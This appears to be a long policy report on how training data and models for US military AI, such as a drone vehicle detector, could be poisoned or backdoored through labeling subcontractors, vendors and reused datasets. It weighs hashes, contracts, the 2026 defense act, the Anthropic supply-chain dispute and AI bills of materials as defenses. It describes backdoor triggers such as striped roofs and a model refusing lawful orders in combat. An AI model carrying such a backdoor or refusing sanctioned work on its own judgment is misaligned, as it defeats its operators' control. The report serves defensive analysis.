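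The NSA describes a similar timing attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule. Attackers can make false edits just before a page is copied, leaving editors no time to remove them, and could alter as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The agency suggests making the schedule less predictable or holding back new edits for review. A program office could likewise vary its flight times. It could also compare photographs with radar images, in which an inflatable tank may look different from a steel one.

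Even honest, unaltered imagery goes out of date. In 2026 a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 100 children. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the strike partly to outdated data and satellite images. CNN reported that American military staff had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούрδου (2026) in HuffPost Greece. People used those records to help choose targets, not to train a model, so the case is only indirect evidence about training data. It does show that the government can keep using its own data after being warned that it is old.

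Old data can make a vehicle detector less reliable even when the labels are correct. If an army starts welding metal cages over its vehicles to stop drones, a detector trained on the previous year's pictures will look for roofs that are now hidden. An audit of the labels would not find this problem.

### One dataset in several programs

The government has good reasons to reuse data, since labeling is expensive and some imagery cannot be collected again. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *AI Acquisition Guidebook* (2022), written for Air Force program managers, advises that all data returned to the government should be ready for AI use, and in some cases prepared further for model training. It also explains that under standard contracts the government gets unlimited rights to data first produced in performing the work. A later program can therefore start from an earlier program's finished data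 with little negotiation.

Reuse changes the risk in two directions. Suppose every dataset has a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If five programs each build their own, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one program has a flawed dataset is

1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096,

or about 10 percent. The chance that all five do is about one in 300 million. If the five programs share one dataset, both chances are 2 percent. Sharing makes it less likely that anything goes wrong but far more likely that everything goes wrong together. It also gives an attacker five systems for the price of one intrusion, so the 2 percent may not stay at 2 percent.

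If two companies train their detectors on the same mislabeled tiles, both detectors can make the same mistake. When both identify a vehicle as a truck, a commander may reasonably treat the second answer as support for the first, even though it adds very little. Testing has the same problem unless the testers have independent data.

When one program finds a flaw in a dataset, someone has to warn the others that use the same data. The guidebook noted in 2022 that the Defense Department had no working repository of its current AI contracts, let alone of the datasets used in each. The property rules are a useful model because they require the government to record each transfer in both the old contract and the new one. A program office could record dataset transfers the same way, including the version number, so that it could identify the affected systems if someone later found a flaw.

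### What a matching hash proves

The NSA's May 2025 guidance on AI data security covers much of this stage. It is advisory, so contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it. Under the guidance, whoever prepares a dataset attaches a hash to each raw file. The recipient recomputes the hashes and discards any file that doesn't match. Before storing the data, the recipient checks it for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, then signs the dataset. Each time training begins, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops training and audits the whole database.

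The hashes have to arrive by a separate route or under a digital signature, because an intruder who can replace both a file and its listed hash can make them match. The vehicle detector's contractor would also have to keep new records when it cuts the imagery into tiles, since each tile is a new file that the program office's original hashes can't verify. The NSA recommends storing each resized or cropped version as a new entry with the change documented. For the detector, that means a million entries, each linked to an original image.

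A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. If a drone takes a picture on Monday, an intruder alters it on Wednesday, and the program office hashes it on Thursday, the altered picture will pass every later hash check. A camera that signed each picture as it took it would make such changes detectable, but the signature wouldn't show whether a tank in the picture was real or inflatable. The NSA similarly acknowledges that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves show whether the content is "true."

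| Problem | Would hashes and signatures reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration during transfer | Yes, if the sender hashed the original and the hash list is genuine | Comparison with the sender's copy |
| Alteration before the first hash | No | An older copy, or another sensor's picture of the same scene |
| Decoys and disguises | No | Radar, reports from the ground, irregular flight times |
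| Old imagery | No, though a signed date helps | An age limit; recent pictures of the same places |
| A flaw in a reused dataset | No | A fresh audit; warnings from other programs that use it |

To find bad data that a hash would miss, the NSA recommends software that looks for statistical anomalies. It also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The second suggestion now looks weaker because Souly and colleagues later found that clean text didn't dilute their attacks on language models.

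The guidance also includes a rule of thumb that a gradual decline in performance suggests the data has aged because the world changed, while a sudden drop suggests tampering. The rule can help detect an attacker who doesn't try to hide, but one who adds a few disguised trucks to each month's imagery will cause a gradual decline that looks like ordinary aging.

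## What can law and contracts make suppliers disclose and secure?

In the vehicle detector program, the program office has a contract only with the prime contractor. It can require the prime contractor to keep a record of every label, but it generally can't give orders to the labeling firm, that firm's subcontractor or the vendor of the pretrained model.

### Why the government's view stops at the first tier

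The companies that a prime contractor hires directly are its first-tier subcontractors, and the companies they hire are the second tier. The government sets requirements for both mainly through flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. For example, the Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause requires contractors that handle protected defense information to secure it, report hacks to the department within 72 hours, and put the same clause in subcontracts that involve the information.

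A flow-down clause passes on duties, but it doesn't show the program office who accepted them. The prime contractor imposes the clause on the labeling firm, which must then impose it on its own subcontractor. If each company does this correctly 90 percent of the time, the clause reaches the second tier only 81 percent of the time. If the subcontractor ignores the clause, the labeling firm is usually the company with a right to sue, and it may prefer to keep the matter quiet.

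Federal rules generally require prime contractors to report their larger first-tier subcontracts to a public database, but this requirement also stops at the first tier. In Project Maven's chain, Google was a first-tier subcontractor, and CrowdFlower, whose workers labeled the images, was in the second tier.

Contracting officers also depend on what bidders tell them. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a set of purchasing rules that took effect in February 2026, bidders state whether they will supply certain telecommunications equipment with ties to China or Russia. If a bidder answers no, the contracting officer may accept that answer unless the officer has an independent reason to doubt it. A prime contractor could give a wrong answer in good faith if a supplier two tiers down never mentioned the equipment.

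The government buys commercial products on lighter terms to attract companies whose customers are mostly private. The lightest terms apply to off-the-shelf items, products that a company sells widely to the public and supplies to the government unchanged. A pretrained model may qualify. One purchasing rule quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) normally forbids contractors to give a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company that the government has barred from contracting. The rule exempts off-the-shelf items, so a prime contractor could apparently still buy a barred vendor's standard model.

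The program office has even less leverage over the vendor of a free open-weight model. The contractor may download the model without buying anything, under a license the vendor wrote. The program office can forbid the contractor to use the model, but it has no contract requiring the vendor to explain how the model was trained.

The program office has the most leverage before it signs the prime contract. It can ask for the name of every labeling company at every tier, the right to inspect their records, and notice before any of them hires someone new. Bidders will probably charge more for this, and some may drop out.

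### Trade secrets and classified information

A direct contract with every supplier would still leave some things hidden. A vendor's list of training sources and a labeling firm's review methods are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and a company can lose trade secret protection if the information becomes public. The program office can offer a nondisclosure agreement, or let an outside auditor read the records and report only the conclusions, but a vendor with millions of other customers may refuse both.

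Classification often keeps information from suppliers. If the government learns that a foreign intelligence service has approached workers at a labeling firm, it may be unable to tell the prime contractor's engineers, who could recheck that firm's labels. Under the Department of War's purchasing rules, senior officials can order a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor and can limit what they disclose about the reason. They must warn other government offices whose purchases face a similar risk, but must keep those warnings confidential.

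These obstacles need different remedies. A stronger flow-down clause won't help if the vendor would rather lose the sale than reveal its data sources, and an uncleared engineer still can't read an intelligence report after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

### What a cybersecurity certificate covers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's program for checking whether contractors protect sensitive information. Level 2 of the program follows a NIST standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026). The government restricts this information but doesn't classify it, and the vehicle detector's image tiles could easily qualify.

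The standard is meant to keep information from getting out, but a training program also needs correct labels. Some controls help with both. Strong login checks make it harder for an intruder with a stolen password to copy or alter the labels, and access logs help investigators identify who did. But like security clearances, these controls don't stop an authorized labeler from choosing the wrong vehicle type, so a labeling firm could pass its assessment while delivering poisoned labels.

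Keeping tiles secret can conflict with catching bad labels. The best way to keep tiles secret is to let few people see them, but having workers at three unrelated companies label the same tiles, a good way to catch bad labels, triples the number of companies that could leak them.

CMMC also works only if companies know which information it covers. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that contractors have told the department its inconsistent marking of controlled information is a major problem. If the program office delivers the tiles without a marking, the labeling firm may not realize that the rules apply.

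In July 2026 the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment starting on November 10. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many companies out of defense work, and cites a cost estimate of more than $7 billion. The first phase continues. As Alspach (2026) explains in *CMMC*, the department can still require contractors to assess themselves, and they must still protect controlled information. With the second phase suspended, most labeling firms that handle such information will assess their own security, though the government carries out some assessments itself.

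The case for the pause is reasonable. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called an assessment a check at one point in time and said, "Compliance doesn't equal security." A labeling firm could pass and then hire a careless subcontractor a month later. According to Harper, the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half supported the pause and some reform, though many respondents presumably would have had to pay for assessments. The companies that perform the assessments also have a financial interest, but they raised a fair question about how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

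Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. For the vehicle detector, the missing assessments mostly increase the risk that someone will steal the tiles. They matter less for the risk of a dishonest labeler, whom the assessors would probably have missed anyway.

### What Congress required in the 2026 defense act

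Congress dealt with tampering more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, enacted on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks," which include model files that run malicious code when opened. The department also had to review its own practices and report to the two Armed Services committees by August 31. The report was to cover only the department's own use of unauthorized AI software, including foreign models. A labeler who secretly runs tiles through a foreign model at a subcontractor's office would be outside that part of the review.

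*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more important for suppliers. It requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then make contractors follow it. The framework must cover supply chain risks, including data poisoning. It must also cover insider threats, but the law mentions these only in connection with the department's own workforce, so a bribed labeler would have to come under data poisoning or "adversarial tampering" instead. This gap may not matter much, because the framework must cover every relevant aspect of security and the listed risks are only a minimum.

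The contract requirements apply to "covered entities," which include companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered AI technology under a contract or other agreement with the Defense Department. That technology includes model weights, source code and the data used to develop a system.

A labeling subcontractor seems to meet half of this definition. Labels are data used to develop the detector, so a company that makes them is plausibly helping to develop covered technology. But its agreement is with the labeling firm that hired it, not the department. On the plainest reading, neither the subcontractor nor the labeling firm is a covered entity.

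| Company | Defense Department contract for this work? | Covered entity? |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor for the vehicle detector | Yes | Yes |
| Its labeling firm | No | Probably not |
| The labeling firm's subcontractor | No | Probably not |
| Vendor of the open-weight model | No | Probably not |
| Enabled Intelligence, under its Sequoia contract | Yes, with NGA, which is part of the department | Probably yes |
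| Seekr, as Enabled Intelligence's subcontractor | No | Probably not |

The department could still reach labeling subcontractors by requiring covered entities to pass the rules down to them. Congress told it to build the framework as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC, whose requirements already flow down to subcontractors that handle protected information. Extending the rules also makes practical sense, because a rule against data poisoning that applied only to prime contractors would miss many of the people best placed to poison the data.

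The department must, however, weigh the security gained from each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and it must tailor requirements to the work each company does. Tailoring could spare a 20-person labeling firm from rules meant for a company that hosts secret model weights. But officials can easily measure delays in weeks and dollars, while nobody knows how many poisoned labels a given rule would prevent. Officials who rely on the numbers they have may therefore undervalue checks on labelers.

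Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). According to the same article, CMMC grew out of the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final only in fall 2025. At that pace, contractors would get final AI security rules in about 2031. Basing the framework on CMMC may slow it further, since the department was still deciding how to change CMMC in fall 2026.

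It is unclear whether the department adopted the section 1512 policy or delivered the August report and the June update. Both documents go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the department to publish them. Until a contract rule takes effect, section 1513 gives the program office no new power over the labeling firm, though the office can copy ideas from the law into its own contract.

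According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI systems from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and other developers tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

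Officials can apply a ban like this only if they know where a model came from. If a vendor fine-tuned a Chinese model, renamed it and sold it as an "aerial imagery model," the program office might buy it without knowing its origin. The ban also covers AI systems, not the people who label data, so it wouldn't exclude a labeler in Russia who draws boxes by hand for an American company. A program that wants to exclude such workers should do so in the contract.

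### Two proposals to make suppliers report more

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would require much more disclosure from companies with defense AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to tell the Defense Department who has access to their model weights and training, and describe any known sabotage or theft. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious model weaknesses within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

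This would tell the program office much of what it doesn't know about a large model vendor, but less about labeling companies. Scale AI's $24 million contract to label data for Maven would have fallen below the threshold on its own, and a small subcontractor would almost never qualify. Enabled Intelligence's $708.3 million contract is large enough, but whether labeling counts as an AI deal would depend on the bill's definitions.

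The bill was only a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8. If it doesn't pass, alone or as part of another bill, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A House subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would instead create a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, which employees of subcontractors "at any tier" could use. The law firm Wiley describes the plan in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), written in June before the full committee took up the draft. A labeler at the subcontractor who saw colleagues marking armored vehicles as trucks could report it to the department without going through either company higher in the contract chain.

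That would be an improvement for workers who know whom they are working for, but an anonymous crowdworker who has never heard of the military customer wouldn't think to contact the Pentagon. The protection is also limited. Under the draft, the department won't take adverse contract action because of a good-faith report alone, but a company might worry about what investigators would find next. Wiley suggests that if the government can widely report weaknesses in unfinished models, contractors may become more reluctant to show it those models.

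### Shutting a supplier out

The government can also exclude a supplier. For information technology in weapons, intelligence and other national security systems, the defense secretary and a few other senior officials can reject a supplier as a supply chain risk or order a prime contractor not to hire it. They must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. This is one of the few powers that apply beyond the prime contractor, but officials can exclude a subcontractor only if they know it is involved.

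In 2026 the department used this power against an American AI company, Anthropic. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, often through other contractors' products. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department formally made that decision on March 3 and soon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

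#### The government's case

Whoever trains a model greatly influences its behavior, and the buyer can't see that influence by reading the weights. In a memorandum supporting the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, and Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

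This concern applies even if the vendor is acting on principle, because a model that refuses a lawful order in combat does the same damage whatever the vendor's motive. A vendor that openly opposes certain uses also has a reason to train the next version to refuse them, and testers might not try the requests that trigger a refusal. The department can't easily review every contractor's use of a model, so a complete break with the vendor may be the only quick option.

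#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said it couldn't do what the memorandum described. According to the Northern District of California, the company gave evidence, unrebutted by the government, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on defense systems, or see what users type. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before the department approves it. The two restrictions were public contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

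The department's own actions also make its fear harder to believe. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, a step that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

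Both sides are partly right about the technology. Anthropic can't change a copy that is already installed, but the department will eventually want a newer version, which Anthropic will train. The department can test that version before using it, but Choudhary and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be found in the weights, so the tests might miss a deliberate flaw. The same doubt applies to the eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the department's classified networks. The technical argument therefore justifies caution about every vendor, and singling out Anthropic is justified only if the department had good reason to distrust it in particular.

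#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under the older law. On September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government under the other, a 2018 law, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

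| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk defined as | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
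| Advance notice | Required, because there was no emergency | A chance to respond afterward was enough |

The different definitions explain part of the split. Lin read the older law as aimed at secret attacks, not at a company that argues openly about its contract. The D.C. Circuit majority gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary meaning, which includes skillfully controlling something. It didn't need to find a bad motive because, it wrote, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

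The courts disagree more directly about why the department acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found no such link. The evidence for Lin's view is fairly strong, since Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and came days before the formal decision. But the department had also demanded the "all lawful uses" term for months, and if it wanted only that term, it might have punished any company that refused.

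Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that the 2018 law covers deliberate, deceptive attacks. If it also covers open contract restrictions, the next vendor has to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

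#### What an exclusion means further down the chain

An exclusion can be hard to apply in a program with many contractors. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said the designation under the older law covered Anthropic only as a formal subcontractor on a specific defense job. A contractor could still use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By the same reasoning, a labeling firm could probably have used Claude to suggest bounding boxes.

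Those statements don't settle how far the surviving designation under the 2018 law extends. A cautious prime contractor would ask all the companies below it in the supply chain whether they use Claude, including for labeling. Most would presumably answer honestly, but the contractor would struggle to check whether a subcontractor's workers had private accounts.

#### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief supporting the request. They called the designation a pretext because Hegseth had announced it before the department prepared its formal reasons (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). They also warned that the ruling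 would "threaten all defense contractors," because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under the 2018 law.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the September ruling remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

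The ruling could also affect what suppliers are willing to tell the government. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, but Michael's memorandum also counted it against the company that an executive had asked about a military operation. A labeling firm that suspects its customer is using a detector unsafely may now hesitate to ask about it.

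## Can a bill of materials make the pipeline visible?

A program office that can't inspect every supplier's records can at least ask the prime contractor for a list of what went into the vehicle detector. Such a list, called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), names the datasets, models and software behind an AI system and records where each came from. In 2023 the Army considered requiring AIBOMs from its AI vendors, but dropped the plan about six months after asking industry for advice.

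### What an AIBOM adds to a software list

The AIBOM is modeled on the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists the components of a computer program. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), an agency of the US Commerce Department formalized the SBOM in 2018. SBOMs are most useful after something goes wrong. When attackers compromised four versions of the Ultralytics package in 2024, a contractor with an SBOM for each of its products could have found the affected products in minutes by searching for those version numbers.

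An AIBOM extends the list to data and models. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests 12 fields for each dataset and nine for each model, in addition to a full SBOM. The fields include the name, version, license, supplier, a hash or similar identifier, and lineage (the earlier dataset or model it came from). Friedman previously led the US government's SBOM work.

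*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends "binding" a dataset to the AIBOM without exposing it. The supplier keeps the dataset and publishes only its hash, which commits the supplier to one exact version. In a dispute, an auditor can check whether the dataset the supplier hands over is the one listed. Until then, the buyer has only the hash, which doesn't reveal what the data contains.

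### A sample entry for the vehicle detector

The entries below are invented. "Checked" means the prime contractor can confirm the entry from its own files or contracts. "Copied" means the contractor is repeating a supplier's statement.

| Component | Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tiles | Name and version | Vehicle tiles, release 3 | Checked |
| Image tiles | Hash | One value for the full set of 1,000,000 | Checked |
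| Image tiles | Origin | 212 drone flights, 2023 to 2025 | Copied from the program office |
| Labels | Supplier | The labeling firm | Checked |
| Labels | Procedure | People drew every box; reviewers looked at one in ten | Copied from the labeling firm |
| Labels | AI models used | None | Copied from the labeling firm |
| Labels | Workers at the subcontractor | | Blank |
| Pretrained model | Name, version and hash | Same as the vendor's published release | Checked |
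| Pretrained model | Lineage | Fine-tuned from a university's vision model | Copied from the vendor |
| Pretrained model | Training data | | Blank; the vendor calls it a trade secret |
| Software | Packages and versions | 143 packages | Checked with a scanning tool |

The five checked entries identify files and companies. All five would still be correct if a labeler took a bribe or the vendor's model had a backdoor from the start. The information that would help someone judge those risks is copied or missing.

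The most misleading entry is probably "None" in the row for AI models, because readers can mistake the labeling firm's belief for a finding. A worker who secretly runs tiles through a commercial model won't have told the firm.

Blank fields can be useful if the contractor leaves them visible. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record "known unknowns" explicitly. They expect many, because the largest commercial vendors often treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. If the field for the subcontractor's workers is blank, the program office knows where to send an auditor.

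Their proposed fields don't mention labeling. The closest is "data processing history," which covers cleaning, filtering, augmentation and curation, but they consider it poorly defined. A contractor could fill in all 21 fields without revealing that a labeling subcontractor exists.

### The Army's request to industry

Project Linchpin was the Army's first program of record for AI, meaning an established program with its own place in the budget. Its purpose was to build a shared pipeline for AI in intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. On October 30, 2023, the office in charge asked companies what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) would cost, what tools it would need, how well it would work and whether there were alternatives, with answers due by December 1, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin*. The office wanted an AIBOM to include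 at least a software bill of materials (SBOM), details of the model and its training data, and the lineage of that data.

The office released a second request the same day, about models that detect and classify objects in labeled video from ground vehicles and in satellite images. So it had systems much like the vehicle detector in mind.

Vendors worried about their intellectual property, because a company that describes its model's design and training data to the government has to trust every official and contractor who can open the file. Young Bang, the Army acquisition official who had proposed the AIBOM, later said the Army wanted to understand security risks, not reverse-engineer anyone's product.

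Trail of Bits, a security company that does research for the Defense Department, supported the idea of an AI bill of materials in its reply to the Army. But Brown, Travers and Khlaaf warned in that reply, *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, that a static list can't provide a complete security audit. For example, an attacker may be able to poison a model just by controlling the order of its training data, and every item on the list would still be genuine. The list also wouldn't cover a model that runs on a vendor's servers, or show which model had produced a particular answer.

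Brown and colleagues wanted the AIBOM to describe the labeling procedure, including whether people or software did the labeling, and to track data through each change. They also recommended measures that a list can't replace, such as signing data and models and checking the data for anomalies.

Trail of Bits judged that compiling an AIBOM by hand would be too expensive for all but trivial systems, partly because outside suppliers hold much of the information. It estimated that developing tools to automate the job would cost $2 million to $4 million, and that a database of AI weaknesses to check the lists against would cost about the same. Trail of Bits builds tools of this kind, so it had some interest in the estimates. Even so, the combined upper estimate of about $8 million is only about 1 percent of the maximum value of NGA's Sequoia labeling contract, and every program could use the results.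 Vendors' refusal to disclose information was probably a bigger obstacle than money, since no tool can fill in what they withhold.

### The "baseball card"

In April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for a short "summary card" instead. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* quotes Bang comparing it to "a baseball card that's got certain stats about the algorithm." The card would also give the algorithm's intended use, according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*. A card for the vehicle detector might list its 91 percent detection rate for vehicles in daylight and its intended use on small drones, but it probably wouldn't name the labeling firm.

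The Army planned to make up for the missing detail by doing more checks itself. Linchpin would provide a secure environment where the Army could test outside models and retrain them on military data. Bang argued that it is easier to keep poisoned data and hidden malicious code out of a government-owned environment. That is true of the Army's own imagery and of the retraining, but Bang also said that industry would develop better algorithms than the Army could. Many models would therefore arrive already trained on data the Army had never seen.

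The retreat was understandable, because if the best vendors refuse to fill in a form, the Army has to buy from others or accept vague answers. But the Army seems to have given up too much. Hashes, software versions and the names of labeling companies reveal little about how an algorithm works, and most vendors could supply them cheaply.

The Army then moved toward matching its precautions to the importance of each system. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) described an AI Layered Defense Framework with three levels of protection. Every AI system would get basic safeguards, and models that the Army cannot allow to be compromised would get the strongest. Program managers would use a toolkit to assess their own systems. A detector that helps find targets would presumably belong in the top level, but a manager who doesn't know about the labeling subcontractor can't include it in the assessment.

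In 2024 the Army expected to fund Linchpin fully in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. But *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army has since decided to fold it into Next Generation Command and Control, its new battlefield network. A general said Linchpin would probably be renamed "AI and ML tools." In August 2026, Army officials told Breaking Defense (2026) that the software company Striveworks was building the network's basic AI layer.

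The Army now emphasizes speed. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes plans to add new models to the network rapidly and let soldiers fine-tune them in the field. In March 2026 the Army announced a "model armory" that would supply AI to units on request (U.S. Army, *Harnessing AI for the future*, 2026). Neither account mentions AIBOMs, and it is unclear whether vendors ever had to fill in the summary card. Fine-tuning in the field would make a handwritten AIBOM out of date almost immediately, because each round of training produces new weights with a new hash.

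### Three pilots at Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the military, also moved away from the full AIBOM, in its case because it had tried one. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots.

The first, called Smurf, produced a thorough AIBOM form with ten categories of questions, from training data to ethics. The team found that readers still couldn't tell from a complete form whether the model was secure. Many answers repeated claims by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and filling in forms by hand would take too long for a large number of models.

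The second pilot, OPAL, applied the form to the laboratory's internal platform for large language models. The team also completed the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that publishers hadn't released or that the team couldn't verify. The team decided that each question should address a specific threat and allow "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and that the form should record the source of each answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers and for the organizations that run the models, since those organizations usually can't answer questions about training.

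OPAL also showed that a list of components doesn't reveal how they might combine into a vulnerability, a problem that better questions wouldn't solve. In the vehicle detector's AIBOM, one entry might describe tiles that include trucks with striped roofs, and another might name the labeling subcontractor. Neither entry is alarming by itself, but someone at the subcontractor could use the stripes as a backdoor trigger.

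For the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), the team replaced many of the publisher's declarations with automated checks. On the Smurf form, a vendor might state whether its model file is safe to open. AIRS instead opens the file under a rule that allows only formats without executable code, and records whether it passed. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories, and the team marked each field as one a user must, should or may provide.

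| Category | Fields | "Must" fields | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 5 | A hash of each file |
| Packaging and serialization safety | 10 | 3 | A scan for file formats that can run code |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | 0 | The model from which this one came |
| Runtime probes | 8 | 0 | Results of a search for backdoors |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | 0 | Benchmark scores |

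All eight "must" fields concern the files' identity or whether they are safe to open, so a model could satisfy every field without anyone testing how it behaves.

The team tried AIRS on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The software accepted an intact weight file, blocked a file in an unsafe format, and rejected a copy in which the team had changed one byte. Anyone with the same files can repeat these checks and should get the same results.

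A check for contaminated training data was much less decisive. It measured how well the model predicted various texts, since models tend to predict text better when they have trained on it. With only 30 examples, the check scored 0.646 in the contaminated test and 0.512 in a control, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to decide what to examine more closely, not whether to accept a model.

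AIRS would need changes before it could help with the vehicle detector. The team designed it for text-only language models and ran the automated checks on just one. The hashes and file checks should work for an image model, but the text probes won't. AIRS examines the finished model's files, not the labels used to train it. If a labeler had trained the detector to classify armored vehicles as trucks, its weights would still load safely and match their hash.

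### What a signed attestation proves

An attestation is a signed statement that someone did a particular thing to a particular file. For a batch of 1,000 tiles, the process could work like this:

1. The labeling firm creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the prime contractor in person.
2. When a worker finishes the batch, the firm's software computes one hash for the tiles and another for the finished labels.
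3. The software writes a statement with both hashes, the date, the worker's ID number and the version of the labeling instructions.
4. The software signs the statement with the private key.
5. The prime contractor computes the hashes again from the files it received and checks the signature with the public key.
6. After training the detector, the contractor signs its own statement, which links the hashes of all the labels it used to the hash of the new weights.

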